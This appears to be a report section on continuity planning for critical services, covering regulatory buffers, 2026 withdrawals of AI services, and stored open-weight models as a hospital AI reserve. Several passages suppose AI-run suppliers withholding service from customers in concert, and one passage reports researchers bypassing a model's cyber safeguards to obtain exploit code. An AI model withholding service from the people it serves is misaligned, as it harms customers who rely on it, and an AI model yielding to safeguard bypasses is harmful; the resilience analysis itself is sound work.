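European regulators also supervise the most important technology suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly sells AI models. The regulators can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection risks a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with annual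 turnover of $365 billion, that is up to $10 million a day, or about $1.8 billion over six months.

They can't fine a supplier for ignoring a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the supplier. That threat works only if the supplier wants to keep its customers, so it is useless against one that has decided to withhold its service.

### The 96-hour standard for American hospitals

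The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, requires them to plan for 96 hours without support from the community. A hospital must work out how long its resources would last and what it would do in that time, which may include saving supplies, cutting services or evacuating. The standard does not require hospitals to hold four days' worth of supplies, although it is often said to.

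For example, a hospital with enough oxygen for 120 hours, generator fuel for 60 and water for 36 has a coverage time of 36 hours, because it can't run without water. It can still meet the standard if it plans to start moving patients well before the water runs out. That plan is reasonable after a local flood, when other hospitals have beds, but poor when the same supplier has stopped serving every hospital in the region.

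Federal rules are also vague about quantities. Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, must plan for food, water, medical supplies and emergency power, but the rules set no general number of days. Hospitals must hold two exercises a year, one of which can be a tabletop discussion. They run their generators for at least 30 minutes a month and for four hours every three years, far short of the 96 hours.

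Four days is short for a supply that takes months to restore. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded a Baxter factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of the country's intravenous fluids. Baxter at first limited hospitals to 40% of their usual orders, and the factory did not return to its earlier output until early 2025. A hospital that had 96 hours' stock and did not cut its use would have run out in less than a week. Many hospitals postponed operations and gave patients fluids by mouth, which helped far more than four days of stock could have.

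### Cash and offline payments in the Nordic countries

Shoppers in the Nordic countries have almost stopped using cash, so a failure of the electronic payment system could leave people unable to buy food. Governments there now treat cash and offline cards as backups and require businesses to maintain them.

Norway strengthened the right to pay in cash on 1 October 2024. Staffed shops must generally accept cash for purchases up to NOK 20,000. Norwegian banks must also be ready to meet higher demand for cash if electronic payments fail. Since 2021, Sweden has required its largest banks to provide enough places to withdraw cash that at most 0.3% of the population lives more than 25 kilometres from one.

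These rules keep cash available as a fallback, but how quickly people could switch to it is uncertain. Norwegians use cash for only 2–3% of in-store payments. If every other method failed, shops would need to take 30 to 50 times as much cash as usual, and most people would first have to get some from cash machines that may depend on the same networks as the other payment methods.

Offline card payments avoid part of this problem. The card's chip checks the PIN, and the terminal stores the payment and sends it to the bank later. Nobody can check the customer's balance at the time of sale, so someone has to accept the risk of unpaid bills, usually with a limit on each card. Sweden's central bank and the payment industry agreed that by 1 July 2026 people should be able to buy food, medicine and fuel this way during a disruption of up to seven days. The arrangement covers physical cards, so customers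 who carry only a phone still need another way to pay.

A duty to accept cash needs to be backed by a duty to be able to record sales without the usual software. In July 2021, criminals attacked the American software company Kaseya, and checkouts stopped working at the Swedish supermarket chain Coop. Coop closed most of its roughly 800 shops as a result, so even customers with cash could not buy anything there.

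### How a duty becomes paperwork

Inspectors find it much easier to check a document than to check whether a hospital could cope without its main supplier. Companies respond by producing good documents, but sometimes even the documents are poor. In 2024 European regulators ran a trial of the technology registers that DORA requires, and only 6.5% of the nearly 1,000 they analysed passed all 116 data-quality checks. Many of the others had just a few errors, and companies were still learning the format. But if a register omits a supplier, a bank can't use it to work out what it would lose if that supplier withdrew.

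Physical stocks are easier to inspect. In Switzerland, industry organisations carried out 806 checks in 2025 and FONES another 26. They found 19 violations, about one for every 44 checks. Yet the country's aviation fuel stocks were short by a quarter that year. The rules gave new importers time to build up their stocks, so much of the shortfall could exist without breaking any rules, and a count of violations would have missed it.

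The list of goods can also go out of date, like the American stockpile recommendations that nobody reviewed for three years. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Digital transformation*, an audit of FONES, found that a new digital programme was improving the monitoring of supplies, but recommended that FONES keep the list of essential goods current. For computer systems, Switzerland has a standard with 108 recommended measures instead of a stock, and a company can complete them all without having a second supplier.

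Emergency plans that nobody has tested can fail badly. In September 2017, Hurricane Irma cut power to the air conditioning at a nursing home in Hollywood Hills, Florida. The home had filed an emergency plan with the county, but its generator did not run the air conditioning. Twelve residents died, although a working hospital was across the street. Federal auditors later visited 154 nursing homes in eight states and found breaches of fire-safety or emergency-preparedness rules at 150 of them.

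Florida responded with requirements that inspectors can measure. Nursing homes must be able to keep the air around residents at or below 81°F (27°C) for 96 hours after the power fails, and must store 72 hours' worth of fuel on site. Many homes needed extra time to comply because they had to buy and install equipment, not just rewrite a plan.

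## AI services withdrawn from customers in 2026

People, not AI systems, decided on the two best-known withdrawals of AI services in 2026. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models, and in August OpenAI gave notice to the coding company Cursor. There is no well-known case of an AI-run supplier withholding anything from its customers, but the 2026 cases give some evidence of how customers cope when an AI service stops.

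### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend software.

The order came three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so customers had no basis for estimating how long the suspension would last.

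The order did not cover American citizens, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government was reacting to a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that this was routine defensive work, and later named eight other models that it said could produce the same code. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders can check its claim about the other models.

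Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, comprising more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited slightly longer.

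*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Anthropic had to accept, as set out in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The commerce department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. A hospital that built a service on Fable 5 after 1 July therefore depended on an agreement between Anthropic and the government.

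Anthropic also added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, before restoring the model. The classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before and passes them to Opus 4.8. A software team that had tested its tools on the original version would have had to test them again.

### What the suspension cost customers

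Few customers had probably come to depend on models that had been public for only three days. The most exposed were companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that such companies might face interruptions and should find every internal tool that called either model. Neither Bove nor Sobhan reports a customer that measured its losses.

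Greenberg Traurig also noted that switching to another model may require a fresh review of data handling, promises to customers and industry rules. Suppose a hospital uses Fable 5 to draft discharge letters and needs 30 days to test a replacement. Staff would have to write the letters themselves for 19 days, until Fable 5 came back, and the tests would still be unfinished. If the hospital had already tested Opus 4.8, it could have switched the same evening. Approving a second model in advance is a cheap buffer, but a model from the same company won't help if that company stops serving the hospital altogether.

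Better measurements of lost work exist for an earlier withdrawal. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there for four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of software developers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, of about 8,000 people, Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block rose at the same time, which may explain part of the recovery.

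In their later analysis of more than 36,000 people, experienced developers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more, and better, code. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the 50% figure is weak evidence. It also comes from a time when developers asked a chatbot for help with pieces of code. AI agents now often do whole tasks, so the same block would probably be more disruptive today.

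### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor sells a code editor that lets programmers choose among AI models from several companies. In June 2026 SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion. It completed the purchase in August, as Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it proposed to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of control, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models during the notice period, including the forthcoming Astra.

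OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract, and said Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI competes with xAI and Cursor, so rivalry is another plausible motive.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. He had a reason to make the loss look small, and many programmers on social media did not believe him. Even if the figure is right, traffic is a poor measure of dependence, as Ford's spending with a supplier was. Cursor's router picks a model for each request. Cursor's *Available models* says the router works less well if a customer blocks either OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and stops working if the customer blocks both. Unless Cursor redesigned the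 router, losing OpenAI would leave the router dependent on Anthropic.

Cursor had plenty of other models. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it already offered Claude and Google's Gemini, and that in July it had begun shipping Grok 4.5, which it built with SpaceX's AI division. Within hours of OpenAI's notice, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

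OpenAI told programmers who wanted to keep using its models to connect their own OpenAI account, install its Codex coding agent inside Cursor, or go through a cloud provider such as Amazon. These options cover chat and agent work on the programmer's own computer, but not Cursor's autocomplete, cloud agents or automations. All three still depend on OpenAI's models, so they would be of little use to a programmer whom OpenAI refused to serve.

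The cut-off apparently did not happen on the proposed date. On 23 November Cursor's *Models & Pricing* still listed three versions of GPT-5.6, and four days later Cursor was still advertising OpenAI models. Truell had said in August that the companies were talking, so they may have agreed on an extension. Cursor may also be getting the models through a partner, since it says partners host some of the models it offers.

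The refusal to supply new models seems to have taken effect, because the list of 23 November included no version of Astra. This kind of withholding is easy to miss because Cursor's customers could still do everything they had done in August, even though they fell behind programmers who could use the newer model.

Windsurf, another coding company, had much less warning in June 2025, when Anthropic cut off most of its direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice and that its other sources of Claude could not meet demand. The purchase later fell through.

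The law gives such customers little protection. The EU's Data Act makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider, but it doesn't require the provider to keep serving them. A bank covered by DORA should have a transition period in its contract. But a bank that needs 18 months to move, like the one in the earlier example, would be about 15 months short even with 76 days' notice.

### Accidental outages

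Accidents interrupt AI services far more often than governments or rivals do, but these interruptions usually last only hours. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or worked badly for 4 hours and 22 minutes because new monitoring software overloaded the system that manages its servers. One such outage every month would total about 52 hours a year, or 0.6% of the time. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 456 hours, about 100 times as long as the December outage.

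The frequency and length of outages vary between suppliers. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) studied the incident records of eight services and found that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. A hospital that can postpone its paperwork for an hour would do better with short, frequent outages, while one that has to retype lost work after every interruption would prefer fewer outages, even if they were longer.

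Most causes of interruptions to AI services are ordinary technical faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined incidents at Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause of failures in language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 serious incidents as failures of infrastructure, model settings, the software that runs the model, or operations. It recommends, among other measures, redirecting requests automatically when something breaks. This works because the supplier wants to restore the service, so it does not help a customer the supplier has decided to cut off.

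The harm to customers is harder to measure, because a supplier can count failed requests but can't see what customers did instead. A delayed answer about a drug interaction could do far more harm than a discharge letter that waits until the afternoon.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Notice | Length | Substitutes | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | 19 days for Fable 5 | Anthropic's other models and its rivals' | No figures for customers' losses |
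| OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 | 76 days | Apparently not yet carried out, except for new models | Grok, Claude, Gemini, or the user's own OpenAI account | 5% of traffic at stake, according to Cursor |
| Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025 | Less than five days, according to Windsurf | Indefinite when it began | Other models, and too little Claude from other hosts | No figures for lost work |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | None | Four weeks | Workarounds and other tools | Disputed, perhaps half of developers' output for two days |
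| OpenAI outage, December 2024 | None | 4 hours 22 minutes | Other suppliers | No figures for lost work |

Preparation mattered most in June 2026, when customers had no notice and could use only what they already had. Cursor's 76 days of notice were enough for a programmer to switch to another model, though perhaps not for a regulated business. Substitutes probably did more than notice to limit the harm. The June order stopped two models but left every older one running, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before.

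A coordinated withdrawal would take away that option. Suppose three suppliers each meet a third of the demand for AI and run at 80% of their capacity. If one stops, the other two have room for half of its customers' work. If two stop, the third has room for only an eighth of their customers' work. Anthropic could easily offer to absorb Cursor's 5%, but serving all of OpenAI's customers would take much more capacity, and none of these cases tested whether another supplier could do it.

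In June 2026, the US government restricted two leading AI suppliers at about the same time. Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The model was new, so the public lost nothing it already had. But a European hospital that relied on Anthropic and kept OpenAI as its backup would have been less protected than it seemed, because both suppliers were subject to the same government.

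These cases also do not show what happens after months without AI. A company can postpone work for 19 days and catch up later, but over a year it would accumulate more work than its staff could clear. If it had cut staff because AI did their work, it would also have to hire and train people before it could recover. In each case, either the supplier wanted to restore the service or rivals were eager to provide a replacement. If AI-run suppliers withheld their services together, customers could not count on the supplier to restore service or on a rival to replace it.

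After the June order, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch". The proposals that followed included keeping models and computers under European control.

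## Stored models and standby computing as an AI reserve

An AI reserve is mostly standby capacity, more like a hospital's backup generator than its stock of drugs. A hospital can't stockpile an AI model's answers because it can't predict what its doctors will ask, but it can store what it needs to produce them: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the software that runs them, reference documents and computers.

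Model weights are unusual among stockpiled goods because using them doesn't deplete them. A hospital with its own copy of a model could run it for years after the supplier stopped serving it, as long as the hospital's machines lasted. The first limit the hospital would notice is speed, because the machines can answer only so many questions at once. This capacity is the equivalent of a physical reserve's drawdown rate.

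### What a working reserve needs

The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so in practice a hospital can store only an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI released one called gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It has 117 billion parameters and, at about 60 gigabytes, fits on a cheap memory stick.

Storing a model is much easier than running it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper on countries that depend on foreign AI, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3 model.

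| Part | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|
| Weights | A local copy, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal tampering |
| Licence | Permission that the developer can't withdraw |
| Computers | Enough for the busiest time of day, plus a spare |
| Power | A connection to the backup generator |
| Operators | People who can restart the system at night |
| Security updates | A way to get fixes and try them out |
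| Tests | Real work sent to the stored model regularly |

The licence for gpt-oss-120b allows commercial use and is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. But a hospital that has the weights can't rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full recipe for its training data.

A computing reserve also needs a plan for power. The US Army is offering companies land for data centres at nine bases. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these companies must be able to keep the base running for 14 days without the public grid.

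GitLab's *AI Continuity Plan* shows how a software company prepares to switch models. All of GitLab's AI features send their requests through one layer of its own software, so it can change the model behind them without rewriting each feature. If a supplier's terms become unacceptable, GitLab tries an alternative on a small scale before redirecting requests to it, and may turn the feature off in the meantime. The switch is quick if the alternative is already in place, but before using a new supplier, GitLab must negotiate a contract and give customers 30 days' notice. GitLab wrote the plan for cases where a supplier starts training on customers' data, but a hospital would need the same steps if its supplier cut off access.

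### Sizing a reserve for a hospital

AI companies measure text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. The number of machines a hospital needs is

machines = (requests a day × tokens per request × peak factor) / (86,400 × tokens per second per machine), rounded up, plus spares.

86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, and the peak factor is the ratio of peak to average demand.

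Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, measured gpt-oss-120b on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, using a benchmark run by the industry body MLCommons. The server produced 71,588 tokens a second while starting 99% of its answers within three seconds. The speed test consisted of summarising health articles from the medical research database PubMed (MLCommons, 2026), a task reasonably close to hospital paperwork.

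Suppose a hospital has 2,000 staff who each make 20 requests a day, and each answer takes 3,000 tokens, including the model's written reasoning. That is 120 million tokens a day, or about 1,400 a second on average. If peak demand is five times the average, the hospital needs about 7,000 tokens a second. That is a tenth of what one server can produce, but the hospital should buy two servers in case one fails.

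Woodward and Rogoyski give a capital cost of $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which would draw 130 to 180 megawatts. That comes to $30,000 to $50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip.

| | One hospital alone | 100 hospitals sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second at the busiest time | 7,000 | 700,000 |
| Servers needed | 1 | 10 |
| Spare servers | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of servers | $480,000 to $800,000 | $2.9 million to $4.8 million |
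| Cost per hospital | $480,000 to $800,000 | $29,000 to $48,000 |
| Power | 21 to 29 kilowatts | 125 to 173 kilowatts |

A hospital buying only two servers might pay more per chip than the owner of a huge cluster, and it might get half the speed Red Hat reached after careful tuning. At that speed, one server would still be enough for the hospital, but the group of 100 would need 20 servers plus spares.

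The single hospital's servers cost $96,000 to $160,000 a year when spread over five years. Running both all the time adds $27,000 to $38,000 a year at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Two engineers at $150,000 each would cost more than the servers and electricity combined, so staffing is the best reason for hospitals to share a reserve. However, a shared reserve works only while the network does, so a hospital might keep one small server for its most urgent tasks.

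The result depends heavily on what staff use AI for. An agent that works through a patient's whole record could easily use 50 times as many tokens as a short answer. If every request were like that, the hospital would need five servers and a spare.

A larger model also costs more. The 64 chips needed to run one copy of Kimi K3 would cost $1.9 million to $3.2 million, and a spare set would double that. Few hospitals could justify this alone, but a region or a country could. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run its own models for government and critical services for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. They describe their figures as orders of magnitude, but the cost of 20 sets of chips for Kimi K3, $38 million to $64 million, falls within that range.

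### How much worse the stored model would be

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so a hospital that couldn't use Chinese models would have a fallback almost three months further behind.

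Other measures give a similar or larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, a difference in score similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute found a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

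For many tasks, a few months hardly matter. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, found in September that both open and closed models could do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, while only closed models could do tasks that take eight to twelve. The measure counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, which is far too unreliable for prescriptions. But drafting a letter, translating a leaflet or summarising a patient's notes takes a person minutes, well under eight hours. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also judge that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for.

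The gap matters much more when defending a network against skilled attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test in which models attacked a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. A security team that looked for weaknesses using only Kimi K3 would probably miss some that an attacker with a better model could find. But Woodward and Rogoyski also note that much routine defence, such as sorting through logs and deciding which fixes to install first, doesn't need the best model.

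A hospital can't tell from an index whether a model is good enough for its own work, so it has to run a trial. Suppose doctors find serious errors in 2% of discharge letters from the closed model and 3% from the stored one. At 400 letters a day, the stored model would produce 12 with serious errors instead of 8, and doctors would have to check more carefully. With a trial of only 200 letters from each model, doctors would find about four with serious errors from the closed model and six from the stored one, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need about 3,800 letters from each model. That is about ten days' worth of letters, so the hospital should run the trial before a cut-off.

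### How an AI reserve expires

A stored model's weights don't decay, but it falls another day behind the leading models every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. If new open-weight models are three months behind at release, and a hospital takes a month to test one and replaces it every six months, the model in use will be between four and ten months behind. By Raschka's measure, gpt-oss-120b is at least 16 months behind, so the server costs above are for a model that is fairly weak by the standards of late 2026.

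This is harmless as long as the hospital's work stays the same and the model did it well to begin with. Outdated information is more dangerous. The training data for gpt-oss-120b end in June 2024, so on its own the model has no information about drugs approved or safety warnings issued since then. The hospital can fix much of this by storing current guidelines and drug lists and giving the model the relevant pages with each question, but someone has to keep those documents up to date.

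Security flaws also build up while a server is switched off, because people keep finding new ones in the operating system and the software that runs the model. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may now be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A server that has been off for a year needs a year's fixes before anyone connects it to patient records.

The chips become outdated more slowly than their price suggests. Lambda, a cloud company, found that the next generation of Nvidia chips ran gpt-oss-120b 22% faster when users were waiting for answers and 29% faster when they weren't, though it had to estimate the older chips' speed from a larger machine. An old server keeps its original speed, so it can still do the work the hospital bought it for. Its main limitation is that it has only eight chips, far fewer than the 64 recommended for Kimi K3.

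Updating software can raise output more than buying new chips. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that software improvements multiplied the output of one type of chip by 2.77 in six months when running DeepSeek-R1, another open-weight model. A hospital that freezes its software avoids unexpected changes but misses such gains.

Using the reserve every day is probably the cheapest way to deal with these problems. If the hospital sends a tenth of its ordinary requests to the stored model, its staff will notice faults early and its engineers will stay in practice. Yearly flu vaccine production keeps the North Carolina plant ready in much the same way.

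### American plans for a computing reserve

The first American plan grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic, when 43 organisations made computers available to researchers studying the virus. They supported more than 100 projects, but this delayed other research and overloaded the staff. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed arranging such help in advance, with signed agreements, rules for activating the reserve and at least one exercise a year. The idea came partly from the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines commit aircraft that the military can call on in a crisis.

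The blueprint put the cost at $2 million a year for an office, another $2 million for the software linking the computers, and an extra 20% of an agency's computing spending. For an agency that spends $500 million on computing, the extra capacity would cost $100 million, so nearly all the money would go to computers.

This reserve would be of little use to a hospital that had lost its AI service, because it would lend computers to researchers who submit project proposals, not run a service around the clock. When the government asked for comments, the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned that an emergency could disable the reserve's own computers and that owners might refuse to lend them when needed. It recommended that owners not be allowed to opt out if their computers matched a need.

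NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, now has a pilot office. The office's report on a discussion exercise is dated December 2024, and it held a workshop in March 2025. Cohen and Patel (2025) explain in *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* that experts in the exercise discussed how to share federal computers in two imaginary disasters. NITRD describes a standby infrastructure as a goal and does not say how many computers, if any, are already set aside.

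OpenAI's proposal is broader. In a letter on 26 May, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked the leaders of Congress for "strategic compute", meaning chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that the government could use at any time to run the most advanced models. Lehane compares this with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and gives the example of the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model securely because it already had a suitable supercomputer.

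OpenAI sells the models that would run on these computers, so it would gain from the plan. Its argument is still partly right, since models improve within months while data centres take years to build. But the comparison with oil overlooks that a refinery can use the government's crude without the producer's permission, whereas the government can't run a closed model on its own computers unless the developer supplies the weights. Lehane doesn't offer to leave a copy that the government could keep using if OpenAI withdrew. The letter also gives no size, cost or release rules for the reserve, and its examples come from national security, not hospitals or utilities.

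The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes a reserve for the military alone. The Pentagon would agree terms with commercial data centres and check their security in peacetime, so that the centres could switch to classified work in a war. The think tank says the military's daily use of AI rose by 4,425% during the first 38 days of the Iran war, to 20 billion tokens a day. That is about 45 times the earlier level, so a system sized for normal use would have met only about 2% of peak demand.

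Token counts alone are a poor guide to how many computers this would take. Four servers like the one Red Hat tested could produce 20 billion tokens a day with gpt-oss-120b. The military presumably uses larger models, and much of its count may be text that the models read, so the true number of servers could be many times higher.

Unless data centres keep spare machines for the military, their other customers will have to give up capacity when the Pentagon activates its reserve. A hospital that rents standby computers could then lose them. It would be safer with its own servers or a contract that specifies which customers have priority.

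### Leaving a closed model's weights with a third party

Businesses that depend on a software company sometimes ask it to leave a copy of its code with a neutral third party, called an escrow agent. The agent releases the code if an agreed event happens, usually the company's bankruptcy or its failure to maintain the product. AI companies could do the same with model weights. After a release, a hospital, for example, would have the model it already uses, with no loss of quality and no need to test a replacement.

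There is no well-known arrangement of this kind for a leading closed model, for good reasons. The model's weights would be very valuable to a competitor or a hostile state, so an AI company would be reluctant to leave copies with outsiders. The company would also lose control over the safeguards that limit misuse. Both risks grow with the number of customers who could receive a copy.

The agreement would have to state exactly what triggers a release. A contract that mentions only bankruptcy would not help a hospital whose supplier was solvent but had stopped serving it. If the supplier could dispute the release in court, the hospital might wait months. Government orders are a harder problem. An American escrow agent that sent the weights of Anthropic's newest models to a hospital in France in mid-June 2026 would probably have broken that month's export order. The weights would need to be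 in France beforehand, with American permission.

Escrow also doesn't provide the computers needed to run the closed model. The hospital would need large enough machines of its own, and someone would have to check regularly that the deposited copy was complete and worked. Escrow might be practical for a few governments that already have secure data centres, but a single hospital would do better with an open-weight model.

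### Local copies and promises between governments

Woodward and Rogoyski think that all but a few countries should give up on training leading models and concentrate on running models domestically. They recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. The fallback should be a local copy with enough computers to run it, because a download site can close as suddenly as an AI service. For the most sensitive work, they want organisations to test the switch from one to the other regularly.

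They also want governments to negotiate access to the best models instead of leaving it to company contracts. Britain, for example, would ask the United States to publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before restricting one, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it cut them off.

The paper gives a reason to doubt such promises. Europe built its Galileo navigation satellites, at great expense, because the United States could deny it GPS, even though the two were close allies. A promise would probably help most in a case like June 2026, when officials acted quickly and gave little thought to allies. It would help less in a serious dispute between the governments, and it binds a supplier only as far as the supplier obeys its government. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) reports that a British parliamentary committee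 warned in July that domestic computing capacity does not guarantee access to American models either.

Open-weight models also carry a political risk. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) notes that the United States reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models. Mozilla reports that the American government debated a ban and decided against it. If the United States had restricted the models and persuaded its allies to follow, the allies' main supply and their fallback would both have depended on Washington. A hospital that already had a copy of a Chinese model could lawfully have kept using it if the ban covered only downloads, but not if it covered use.

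### The EU's four levels of cloud control

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. Three companies from outside Europe hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, and the Act would make public bodies consider what could happen if a foreign government interfered with them. It would also sort cloud services into four levels, which the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, explains in detail.

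| Level | Main requirements | Could an American-owned company qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps its infrastructure and customers' data in the EU | Yes, if it guarantees that it need not report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government |
| 2 | Also runs the service entirely with staff and equipment in the EU, holds an EU security certificate and lists all its software components | Yes, if it protects the service from foreign access, sanctions and trade controls |
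| 3 | Is owned and controlled in the EU | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as meeting its conditions |
| 4 | Also holds a "high" security certificate and controls all its software, free of foreign control | No |

Nearly every company that sells cloud services to the public sector would have to meet level 1. National governments would assess the risks in sectors such as health, energy and water, then decide which services need a higher level. Private companies in these sectors could make similar assessments, and the Commission could later require some of them to.

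Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, wants to ensure that nobody can activate a "kill switch". She said that American law makes level 3 difficult for American companies, but that most public services would need only level 1 or 2. A hospital at level 2 could therefore still depend on an American company, which would have to show that it could keep the service running despite American trade controls. Anthropic could not do this for its two newest models in June 2026.

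The Act is still a proposal, and Parliament and the national governments must agree on a text before it becomes law. Inside Global Tech expects the four levels to be one of the main points of dispute. Even if the Act passes, cloud companies would not know which level they needed for a given service until governments finished their risk assessments.

The levels also concern who controls a service, not whether it has a backup, so a hospital could keep its records on a level 4 cloud and still lose its AI if it had no stored model and no computers to run one. A less prominent part of the proposal might help more by letting public bodies across the EU share data centres and cloud services through a voluntary federation and charge one another limited fees. A hundred public hospitals could then share a dozen servers, if they agreed beforehand whose requests came first when the servers were full.

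## Trained staff and manual procedures as standby capacity

A hospital with no stored model, or no servers to run one, can still do the work by hand if it has staff who know how. These staff are standby capacity, and like an idle factory, they may not perform well when needed.

### What keeps people ready

A head count overstates what a standby workforce can do. Staff also need recent practice, procedures they can read when the computers are off, equipment that works by hand, and a manager with the authority to switch to manual operation.

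*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies and found many cases where something on this list was missing. Hospitals lost their protocols for urgent conditions, which were kept on an internal website that failed along with their other systems. Clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. The review also included Reddit posts in which nurses described giving patients bells and whistles to replace the call alarms. Those posts are anonymous, so they are weaker evidence than the studies.

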